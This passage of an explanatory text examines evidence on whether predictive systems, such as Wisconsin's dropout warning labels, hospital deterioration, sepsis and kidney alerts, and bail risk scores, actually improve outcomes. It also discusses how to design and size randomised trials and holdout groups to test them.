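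These figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone, so Perdomo and colleagues looked for a jump in graduation at the line between moderate and high risk, in four steps:

1. They identified the rule. DEWS adds a margin of error, almost always about 0.03, to the forecast and gives a high-risk label if the total is below 0.785. A student with a forecast of 75.4% is therefore high-risk and one with 75.6% is moderate-risk, although their prospects are practically identical.
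2. They kept only students within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. This left 1,888 students.
3. They fitted a straight line to the graduation results on each side. Students with higher forecasts tend to graduate more often whatever their label, and the lines allow for that trend.
4. They extended both lines to the cut-off and measured the gap between them.

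Steps 3 and 4 amount to fitting one equation:

Y = α + τH + γd + βdH,

where Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, d is the distance from the cut-off, and H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one. The slope is γ on the moderate-risk side and γ + β on the high-risk side. At the cut-off d is zero, so the gap is τ, the effect of the label.

The estimate of τ was 4.8 percentage points in favour of the high-risk label (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the threshold between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points in favour of the moderate-risk label (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

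The researchers found no bunching of scores just below the cut-off, which would be expected if schools could adjust scores to get students the high-risk label. The groups on either side of the cut-off had similar attendance, racial makeup, family income and disability rates. Halving the width of the band gave an estimate of 5.7 points, and doubling it gave 2.4. Perdomo and colleagues consider these results consistent, and the wide intervals do overlap, but the estimate halved when more students were included, which is a reason not to rely on the figure of 5.

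The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the data can't rule out zero benefit. If the label had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 17% of the time. A randomised trial with the same 1,888 students would have had a standard error of about 1.7 points, assuming that about 83% of them graduate, because it would only need to compare two averages. A regression discontinuity must also estimate two slopes and measure the gap at the edge of the data on each side, which doubles the standard error. Including more students would reduce the error, but they would be further from the cut-off, where straight lines may no longer fit.

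The result also applies only to students with forecasts near 75%, and a student with a forecast of 30% may need quite different help. Because the comparison is between two DEWS labels, it doesn't measure the effect of using DEWS rather than not using it. For example, a counsellor who ignores the labels and reads the forecasts will treat students at 75.4% and 75.6% alike, so any resulting benefit won't appear as a jump in outcomes between the two labels.

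The researchers looked for such wider effects by testing whether adding DEWS's output to a student's other data improved predictions of graduation, as it should if the output influences graduation. The predictions barely improved, with an AUC of 0.863 with the output and 0.862 without it. The test relies on small differences between each year's version of DEWS, which may not have been large enough to reveal an effect.

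Randomised trials of other dropout warning systems give little reason to expect a large effect. One trial in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no change in suspensions or low grades.

### Would school-level data do as well?

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether Wisconsin needs forecasts for individual students. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district. From about 40,000 students who were not in either model's training data, they picked the 11% to whom each model gave the lowest forecasts. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among students picked with the full model and 68% among those picked with the school-level model.

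The full model is better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, up to a limit of 100%. A student at 98% could gain only two points, but students on both lists are far enough below 100% to gain all five. With about 65,000 students in each grade, either list has about 7,150 names, and tutoring everyone on it would produce about 360 extra graduates. The argument works for any effect within the interval from the regression discontinuity, including zero, in which case neither list helps.

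School-level data are cheaper to collect and can guide help that a list of individual students cannot, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. But targeting by school misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students in the test were off the school-level list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The approach also depends on the sharp income divisions among Wisconsin's districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work in a place like New York City.

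The weak assumption is that help works equally well for everyone on both lists. Students on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help, as the researchers suggest. But help might instead benefit students at the highest risk most. The regression discontinuity can't show which is true, because it measured the effect at only one level of risk. A trial that gave the same help to students from both lists could test this.

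### When to act on such evidence

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. A Wisconsin school that already receives the labels loses little by using them, so a probable benefit of a few points is reason enough to continue. The same evidence is too weak to justify another state paying for a similar system, because zero benefit is quite possible and school-level data might do the same job.

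For a costly or risky decision, the estimated effect should be larger than any bias the design could plausibly leave. The 16% reduction in Escobar's study is no larger than those reported for TREWS and COMPOSER, but it is more convincing because the comparison hospitals were treating similar patients during the same period. Any rival explanation would require something outside the programme to have improved care at each hospital just as the system arrived. Because the estimate is precise and the outcome is deaths, a similar hospital could reasonably adopt the whole programme, including the remote nurses, and keep measuring results.

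The San Diego results justify keeping the alert there and testing it elsewhere, but not promising another hospital 17% fewer deaths. Boussina and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials at several centres. The RWJBarnabas result gives other hospitals that already have the Epic index good reason to try sending its alerts to emergency teams, preferably in a few wards at a time so the rest can serve as a comparison.

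Several studies that agree are stronger evidence if they don't share a weakness. Taj and colleagues found nine studies of AI systems that gave live advice to doctors and nurses in general medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, including three non-randomised studies: those of TREWS and COMPOSER, and Escobar's study of 19 hospitals. The reviewers rated two of these three at moderate risk of bias and one at serious risk. They declined to average the TREWS and COMPOSER results because the TREWS study compares quick with slow confirmation of alerts, while the COMPOSER study compares outcomes with the alert to a prediction of outcomes without it.

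## Randomised trials in hospitals and courts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter blood. It causes no symptoms, doctors often miss it, and hospital patients who have it are almost ten times as likely to die as other patients. Many hospitals therefore use software that alerts doctors when routine blood tests reveal it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested one of these alerts on 6,030 patients in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert made no overall difference, and at two of the hospitals more patients died with it than without it.

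### An alert that was almost always right

The software tracked creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A rise of 0.3 mg/dL within two days, or to one and a half times the lowest level of the past week, counted as kidney injury. When someone opened the chart of a patient who met this definition, the software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them a visible or silent alert. The visible alert popped up for anyone who could order treatment and offered a set of tests, but gave no advice on treatment. The silent alert went into a log that the patient's doctors could not see.

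Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. The alert was therefore right 99.8% of the time, and an accuracy check would have shown almost no problems.

| Outcome within 14 days | Alert shown | Alert silent |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death (main outcome) | 653 of 3,059 (21.3%) | 622 of 2,971 (20.9%) |
| Death, all six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |
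| Death, four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |

Judging the alert by how many flagged patients died would have been misleading. At the two non-teaching hospitals, its positive predictive value for death was 15.6% when doctors saw the alert and 8.6% when they didn't, so the extra deaths would have looked like better accuracy.

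However, the harm may not be real. Before the alert went live at either non-teaching hospital, Wilson and colleagues planned to test whether its effect differed between hospitals. That test gave a borderline result (p = 0.05). They divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so finding one split with a striking contrast is less surprising than it looks.

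Other evidence makes it less likely that the increase in deaths was due to chance. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at the non-teaching hospitals died within 14 days, the same as in the silent group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for patients' condition at the start still leaves a relative increase in deaths of 58%, down from 82%.

The researchers looked for a cause but found none. Doctors who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often (for 38.4% of patients, against 34.8%). Too much fluid can be dangerous, but this difference did not account for the deaths. Medicines, visits from kidney specialists, the type of clinician who got the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain them either. The alert may have distracted staff from more important problems, or pushed them to act when they should have waited.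 Large hospitals may also have safeguards that the smaller ones lack, such as checks on drug doses. These are guesses, but they give a small hospital good reason to test such an alert before relying on it.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of such alerts, including this one. Six were randomised. Across the 12 studies that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 4% lower with alerts, with an interval from 11% lower to 3% higher. If alerts usually raised deaths as much as they seemed to at the two non-teaching hospitals, the combined risk would be far higher. But the analysis did not separate teaching from non-teaching hospitals, so we can't tell from it whether alerts are dangerous in some hospitals.

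Kidney injury was 9% less likely to get worse with alerts. The reduction was 15% in studies that, unlike the trial by Wilson and colleagues, paired the alert with treatment advice or a package of care. However, randomised and non-randomised studies gave different results for this outcome, and the packages of care did not clearly reduce deaths. Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, which could mean either that patients were sicker or that doctors were more attentive in treating them.

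### What silent alerts add

With silent alerts, the software selects the comparison group in the same way as the patients whose doctors see the alerts. Suppose an alert flags one patient in ten and cuts deaths among those patients from 10% to 8%. With silent alerts, researchers can compare only flagged patients and look for a gap of two percentage points. Without silent alerts, they have to compare everyone on the wards, where the gap is only 0.2 points. If 1% of unflagged patients die, the second comparison needs about twice as many admissions.

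As in St. Louis, the silent group also provides an accuracy check that the alerts have not distorted.

Only the first alert for each patient gives a fair comparison, because later alerts partly depend on how staff responded to the first. In the kidney trial, doctors who learned from visible alerts could also treat patients whose alerts were silent, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the alert's effect changed over the 22 months of the trial, so this probably mattered little.

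### A score based on nurses' notes

The most encouraging result comes from CONCERN, the nursing-notes score mentioned at the start. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more than the rules require. CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the risk that the patient will get worse in the next 24 hours, and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone or require a response.

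Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units to show the CONCERN icon. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, with 181 deaths among 33,024 stays in the CONCERN group and 265 among 27,869 in the other group. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% interval, 22% to 47%). NEJM Clinician estimates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients.

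The crude death rates differ by more, 42%, but 12 of the 37 units without the icon were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 with it. The adjusted figure allows for this difference.

Two other doubts remain. First, the analysis counted only each patient's first serious event, so a patient who died in intensive care after an unexpected transfer there counted as a transfer rather than a death. Unexpected transfers were 25% more likely with CONCERN. The adjusted results correspond to about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers. If a third of those extra transfers ended in death, only about two-thirds of the apparent reduction in deaths would remain.

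The other doubt is that the trial excluded patients whose doctors had ordered staff not to resuscitate them, if the order came before any of the events in the trial. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient sooner. That patient would then be excluded from the CONCERN group, while a similar patient in the other group would still be counted. There were only 446 deaths in total, so a modest difference in exclusions could affect the result. Given the size of the effect, I still expect some real benefit, but probably a smaller one than the reported figure.

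Patients also had shorter hospital stays with CONCERN. The preprint gives the reduction as 11.2%, although its averages, 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours without, differ by 8.6%.

A trial of 15,965 patients also found fewer deaths when software alerted doctors to high-risk heart tracings. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that, among patients with such tracings, 0.2% died of heart problems when doctors got the alert and 2.4% when they did not. The confidence interval for the reduction in these deaths runs from 44% to 99%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. These patients got more intensive care when doctors received the alert, which may be how it helped.

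### SCREEN and the stepped-wedge design

A stepped-wedge trial, in which wards adopt a system in random order, suits a hospital that wants every ward to have it eventually. With three groups of wards, the schedule looks like this:

| Wards | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Silent | Active | Active | Active |
| Group B | Silent | Silent | Active | Active |
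| Group C | Silent | Silent | Silent | Active |

The SCREEN trial used this design to test a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes how all 45 wards began with silent alerts and five more switched to active alerts every two months. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and confusion or drowsiness. A nurse and a doctor then had to acknowledge it.

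In the trial, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days with screening, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) without it. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (95% interval, 7% to 23%), and HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) led with that finding.

Both results can be true because most patients without screening came early in the trial and most patients with it came late, after the pandemic had begun. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, notes that 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. More of them also had weakened immune systems. A hypothetical trial shows how this can hide a benefit:

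| Period | Deaths with silent alerts | Deaths with active alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 105 of 3,000 (3.5%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| During the pandemic | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 132 of 3,000 (4.4%) |
| Whole trial | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) |

The alert cuts deaths by 20% in each period, but the totals are identical because three-quarters of the patients with active alerts arrived during the more dangerous period.

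The adjustment compares wards with active and silent alerts at the same time. In a standard model for this design, of the general kind that the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets out for SCREEN, the chance of death p for a patient on ward i in period j is

ln(p) = μ + βⱼ + uᵢ + θXᵢⱼ,

where μ is a baseline, βⱼ is the effect of the period, uᵢ is the effect of the ward, and X is 1 if the ward's alerts are active and 0 if they are silent. The relative risk is e^θ, so SCREEN's figure of 0.85 corresponds to a θ of about −0.16.

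The model gives each period a single effect, which assumes that the pandemic changed the risk by the same proportion on every ward. But hospitals turned some wards into COVID-19 wards and others into intensive care units. The researchers left out the data from wards that had become intensive care units, but the risk could still have changed by different proportions on the remaining wards. The adjusted result is still a better guide than the crude one, which doesn't account for the period at all, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from a trial that ran both kinds of ward side by side throughout.

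Some other outcomes were worse with screening, even after adjustment. The odds were 20% higher for newly needing dialysis, 24% higher for a cardiac-arrest call, and 30% higher for a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. A hospital that adopts the alert should therefore monitor these outcomes as well as deaths. Researchers still choose the design to test AI systems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) plan to use it for one that predicts cardiac arrest, in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

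### A bail score in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go home on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must first pay cash bail. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used a randomised trial to test whether a risk score changes these decisions. They know of no earlier randomised trial of such a score with real judges and real cases.

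The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history. It rates, on a scale from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received the score and the recommendation for even-numbered cases, and neither for odd-numbered ones. Only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not arrange for a particular case to get the score, and the method worked much like a coin toss.

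The first 12 months of this 30-month trial gave the following results for 1,891 people:

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to about $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Higher cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

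Chance could easily produce every one of these differences. The score may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high ratings, but Imai and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. The data can't rule out a useful effect either. For new crimes, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points.

### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

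In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data to ask whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person went on to offend or miss court, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither on a signature bond.

Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, because of the selective labels problem. But the random assignment makes it possible to compare how often it happened in the two groups. The figures for new crimes from the first paper illustrate the method:

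| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The first row shows mistaken signature bonds, which are 1.1 points rarer with the score, and the second shows correct ones, which are 0.7 points more common. Because of the random assignment, both groups should have the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond, apart from chance. Any of them who did not get a signature bond got needless cash bail. The 0.7-point rise in correct signature bonds therefore means a 0.7-point fall in needless bail, even though nobody knows the total. The two kinds of mistake together fell by just under two points, far less than the margin of error of about seven. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for differences between cases, likewise found no significant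 improvement.

The trial never let the recommendation decide a case, so evaluating the score alone is harder. In the group without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the recommendation was cash bail. Their later behaviour shows how many of them would have paid bail needlessly. The judge imposed cash bail on 89 others for whom the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for such cases. Across that range, always following the recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did, and would not clearly have prevented more crimes or missed court dates.

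This is a fair criticism of the recommendations but a weak criticism of the risk ratings behind them. The local formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge imposed it on 25%. When about 5% of people commit a violent crime, a rule that imposes bail on 36% must be wrong at least 31% of the time by this measure, however well it ranks people. A more lenient formula could use the same ratings and make fewer mistakes.

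### Utah and the triage score

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial of the same score in four Utah counties. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so the judge saw the score either at all of a person's arrests or at none of them. Judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had seen.

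Utah's judges were much harsher than the formula recommended. When they didn't have the score, they released about 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the formula would have recommended this for 66%. When they had the score, they released nearly 24%, an increase of about five percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. The paper's tables imply that about 16% of defendants whose judges didn't have the score were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 17% of those whose judges had it, a difference that chance could explain.

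In Dane County, seeing the score also raised the share of the judge's decisions that matched the recommendations, from 69.9% to 75.5%. But the judge imposed cash bail more often when the formula recommended it and less often when it didn't, and the two changes cancelled out. In Utah, most disagreements were cases in which the judge was harsher than the formula recommended, so moving towards the recommendations meant more releases. The same risk score had different effects because the judges and the local formulas differed.

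The paper also proposes a "triage score", which considers what a defendant would do under cash bail as well as if released. It sorts defendants into four groups, much like the four groups of patients who would live or die with or without treatment:

| Group | If released | Under cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest |
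| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest |

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released, so an ordinary risk score would treat them alike. Cash bail would lower the first person's chance to 10% and leave the second person's at 40%. A court assigns a loss of 10 to an arrest and 1 to cash bail, plus 2 more if the person would not have been arrested without bail. Releasing either defendant has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10, or 4. Cash bail for the first has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 3.2, so bail is better. For the second, it is 1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2, or 6.2, so release is better.

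The calculation adds up separate losses for the outcome under each decision, so it needs only the two risks and not the share of defendants in each group.

Those two risks are still hard to estimate because the trial randomised who saw the score, not who got cash bail. Estimating the effect of bail therefore requires assuming that judges relied on nothing outside the files. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County, where lawyers spoke at the hearings. Imai and colleagues offer the triage score as a framework for judging decisions but have not built one for courts to use.

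### Predictions, responses and settings

The trials don't line up by how accurate their predictions were:

| Trial | Quality of predictions | Change in decisions or care | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis alerts | AUC of 0.88 on old records | A nurse assessed the patient | No clear difference |
| Kidney alert | 99.8% correct | Slightly more tests and fluids | None overall; possible harm at two hospitals |
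| CONCERN | AUC of about 0.95 in development | More transfers to intensive care | Fewer deaths |
| SCREEN | A simple three-sign rule | After an alert, twice as many patients got fluids | Fewer deaths after adjustment |
| Dane County | No clear gain over the judge | Judge followed the recommendation slightly more often | No clear difference |
| Utah | The same score as Dane County | More releases | No clear change in new crimes |

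The kidney alert was almost never wrong but did not help, while SCREEN's crude rule seems to have saved lives. The response to the alerts explains part of this difference. In SCREEN, 14.4% of patients got intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an active alert, compared with 6.8% after a silent one. Doctors also have proven treatments for sepsis, but none for kidney injury as a whole.

CONCERN fits this account less well, because hospitals didn't change their rules for responding to sick patients. If the extra transfers alone explained the benefit, almost every one of them would have had to save a life. Most of any real benefit must therefore have come from changes in care on the wards, which the trial didn't measure. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar approach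 over 10,422 hospital visits. Staff saw a patient's estimated risk but did not have to act on it. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, describes a continuously updated display for heart patients based on their bedside monitors. Trials like these test the combined effect of the information and how staff choose to respond to it.

These comparisons cannot show how much the predictions contributed, because the trials also differ in patients, staff and treatments. A single trial could measure this by using a different score in each of two groups to trigger the same response. A hospital might find that SCREEN's simple rule works as well as an AI model, or that the score that ranks patients more accurately saves more lives.

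For the same reason, a trial with no clear effect does not show that the predictions were wrong. Among flagged cases, a system's effect is roughly

effect = c × b,

where c is the share of cases in which it changes what people do, and b is the average benefit of that change. If either is near zero, so is the effect, however good the predictions are.

In the kidney trial, the alert led to fluid orders for an extra 3.6% of patients. Even if fluids had prevented a bad outcome in one of every ten of those patients, the main outcome would have improved by only 0.36 percentage points. The trial could not have detected a change that small, because its interval ran from 1.4 points better to 2.7 points worse. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often. If each changed decision had cut the chance of a new crime by ten percentage points, the rate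 of new crime would have fallen by about half a point, which was also too little for the trial to detect.

Researchers can check whether the predictions were wrong by looking at the silent group. In St. Louis, patients with silent alerts died far more often than patients without alerts, so the trial's null result came from what happened after the pager went off.

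## How to run a controlled check, and what it costs

The hospital and court trials randomised who saw a prediction. Researchers can also randomise the content of the prediction or the action that follows it. Each design answers a different question, as these examples for a score that predicts hospital readmission show:

| What chance decides | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff see the prediction | Does the system help? | Nurses see the real score for half of the patients |
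| The content of the prediction | Does the prediction affect the outcome? | A coin toss labels each patient high-risk or low-risk |
| The action that follows | Does the treatment work? | A coin toss decides which patients get a follow-up call |

The answers can differ. Suppose a follow-up call lowers any patient's chance of readmission by five percentage points, and nurses call everyone labelled high-risk and no one labelled low-risk. Randomising the calls would show that they work, and randomising the labels would show that labels affect outcomes. But if nurses used to call every patient, introducing the score would increase readmissions, because nurses would stop calling patients labelled low-risk. Randomising whether nurses see the score would reveal this increase directly.

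A hospital deciding whether to use a system therefore needs the first design. Randomising the action is more useful for building better systems. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that forecast a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, and randomised trials of the treatment provide the best training data for these models.

### Predictions assigned by coin toss

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn the second design into a test for outcome performativity:

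1. For each case, toss a coin to choose between two predictions, such as "will repay" and "won't repay".
2. Let people act on the prediction as they normally would, and record the outcome.
3. Compare the outcome rates of the two groups with a standard test, such as the chi-squared test. If chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time, conclude that the predictions affect the outcome.

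The coin toss matters because real predictions reflect differences between cases. Rain is more common on days forecast to be wet, although the forecast doesn't cause it. If the forecasts were chosen by coin toss, rain would be equally common after wet and dry forecasts.

A test that assigns labels by coin toss needs no working model, so developers can run it before they build one. But people have to act on meaningless predictions, and in a hospital, about half of the patients who need care would get a low-risk label. A hospital could limit the coin toss to patients near the alert threshold, for whom either label is defensible, but it would then learn only about those patients.

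Finding no difference doesn't prove that predictions have no effect. Forecasts that pupils will drop out might motivate some and discourage others, leaving the overall dropout rate unchanged. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can miss such effects. The test can also give wrong results when outcomes take years to appear or staff record them incorrectly.

The paper applies its test to real data only once, using data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. It treats the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position significantly affected clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only about half of the random samples of 100,000 drawn from the men's data. A position on a page isn't really a prediction, so this is weak evidence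 about how the test would perform on real forecasts.

### How many cases a trial needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²],

where p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates under the two predictions and 3.841 is the chi-squared value needed for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 20% and 25%, this is 3.841 × 0.6975 / 0.005, or about 536.

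With 536 cases per group, however, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. The standard error of the difference is 2.55 percentage points, so a significant result requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, or five points. The true gap is also five points, and chance makes the observed gap smaller than that about as often as it makes it larger. The formula gives such a low detection rate because it sets the chi-squared value of an average result equal to the significance threshold.

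Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. The true gap must then be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires

N = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

cases per group. For 20% and 25%, this gives about 1,100, roughly twice as many. The same formula applies to trials that randomise who sees a prediction:

| Outcome rate without the system | Outcome rate with it | Cases per group for 80% power |
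|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1,100 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 3.1% | 2.6% | 17,000 |
| 3.1% | 2.9% | 114,000 |

The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample size. A trial as large as SCREEN, with about 30,000 patients in each group, would probably miss a fall in deaths from 3.1% to 2.9%, even though that fall would save 200 lives per 100,000 patients.

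Withholding a helpful system also leaves the control group worse off. If the system cuts the rate of bad outcomes from 25% to 20%, a control group of 1,100 people will have about 55 more bad outcomes than it would have had with the system. If the system is harmful, the control group is better off without it.

### Patients, doctors, wards or weeks

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient, but the same doctors then treat both groups. A doctor who learns from the alerts may also treat patients without alerts differently, which was a risk in the kidney-alert trial. This is called contamination, and it makes the alerts' effect look smaller.

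Suppose an alert lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 25% to 20%, but a third of the benefit also reaches patients without alerts. Their rate falls to 23.3%, and the trial needs about 2,400 patients per group instead of 1,100. The larger trial would still understate the benefit by a third.

Randomising whole wards prevents much of this. But patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes are correlated, like the errors in forecasts for one hurricane. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

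1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of patients per ward and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients on the same ward. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial needs about 2,200 patients on 22 wards in each group. Even with 1,000 patients per ward, it would need 12 wards in each group. The St. Louis trial had four.

Randomising doctors is a compromise that works best when each patient has one main doctor. A hospital with few wards or doctors could instead switch the system on and off in randomly chosen weeks. But staff may remember what they learned in the weeks with alerts, so this method suits simple reminders better than systems that teach doctors what to look for.

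### When the design changes people's decisions

A trial can also change how people respond to predictions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider a judge who sees a risk score in only half of all cases. The judge might ignore the score to treat everyone consistently, but might rely on scores if every case came with one.

In this model, a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it with probability b + a × s. Here s is the share of the judge's cases that come with a score, b is the probability when that share is close to zero, and a is how much the probability rises as the share goes from zero to one. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and the recommendations call for cash bail 30 percentage points more often than the judges would impose it. In a trial where every judge sees the score in half of all cases, the probability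 is 0.4, and the score appears to raise the use of cash bail by 12 points. In a trial where one judge sees it in every case and an otherwise identical judge never does, the probability is 0.6 for the first judge, and the difference between them is 18 points. A court that ran only the first trial would underestimate the effect of full adoption by a third.

The error can also go the other way. Judges with limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings may follow fewer of them as the warnings become more common. A trial that shows judges the score in half of all cases would then overestimate the effect of full adoption. Raji and Liu also model judges who lose trust as they see more wrong predictions.

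Raji and Liu simulated these behaviours with data from the Dane County trial, which had only one judge. Changing how the simulated judges were exposed to the score changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but barely changed it for white men. Because Raji and Liu built the behaviours into the simulation, the results show how much the design could matter, not how judges really behave. Imai and colleagues had tested whether one case's score affected later decisions and found no effect. But about half the cases had a score throughout their check, so it could not detect a response to changes in that share.

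Raji and Liu suggest randomising judges as well as cases. With only two judges, nobody could separate the effect of the score from differences between the judges. A large court could show the score to some judges in every case, to others in half of their cases and to the rest in none, to measure whether exposure to the score affects their decisions.

### How large a withheld group should be

A trial measures a system's effect over a fixed period, and drift can later make the result out of date. Permanently withholding predictions for one group lets evaluators keep measuring the effect, and it provides retraining records that the predictions haven't altered. Patients who were scored but not treated are a poor substitute for this group, because doctors' reasons for not treating them may also affect their risk.

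Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be for retraining. If it is too small, the next model will be inaccurate. If it is too large, many patients miss out on the score. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the total number of patients, n is the number in the withheld group, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n withheld patients.

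In a hypothetical example, 100,000 patients have a 10% chance of a bad outcome without a score. With one, the chance is 8% plus 20/n, so it falls as the training group grows:

| Patients withheld | Bad outcomes, withheld group | Bad outcomes, everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 8,820 | 9,020 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 7,980 | 8,480 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,380 | 8,380 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,480 | 8,480 |
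| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4,830 | 8,830 |

It is best to withhold the score from 10,000 patients. Withholding it from 2,000 leads to 640 more bad outcomes than that, while withholding it from 18,000 leads to only about 70 more, so it is safer to err on the large side. With four times as many patients overall, the best number to withhold it from doubles to 20,000.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies between updates. One version of the method gives a best group size of 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438) and another gives 13,313, but the expected number of cases is almost the same for both. They didn't have the score's original data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with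 more training records.

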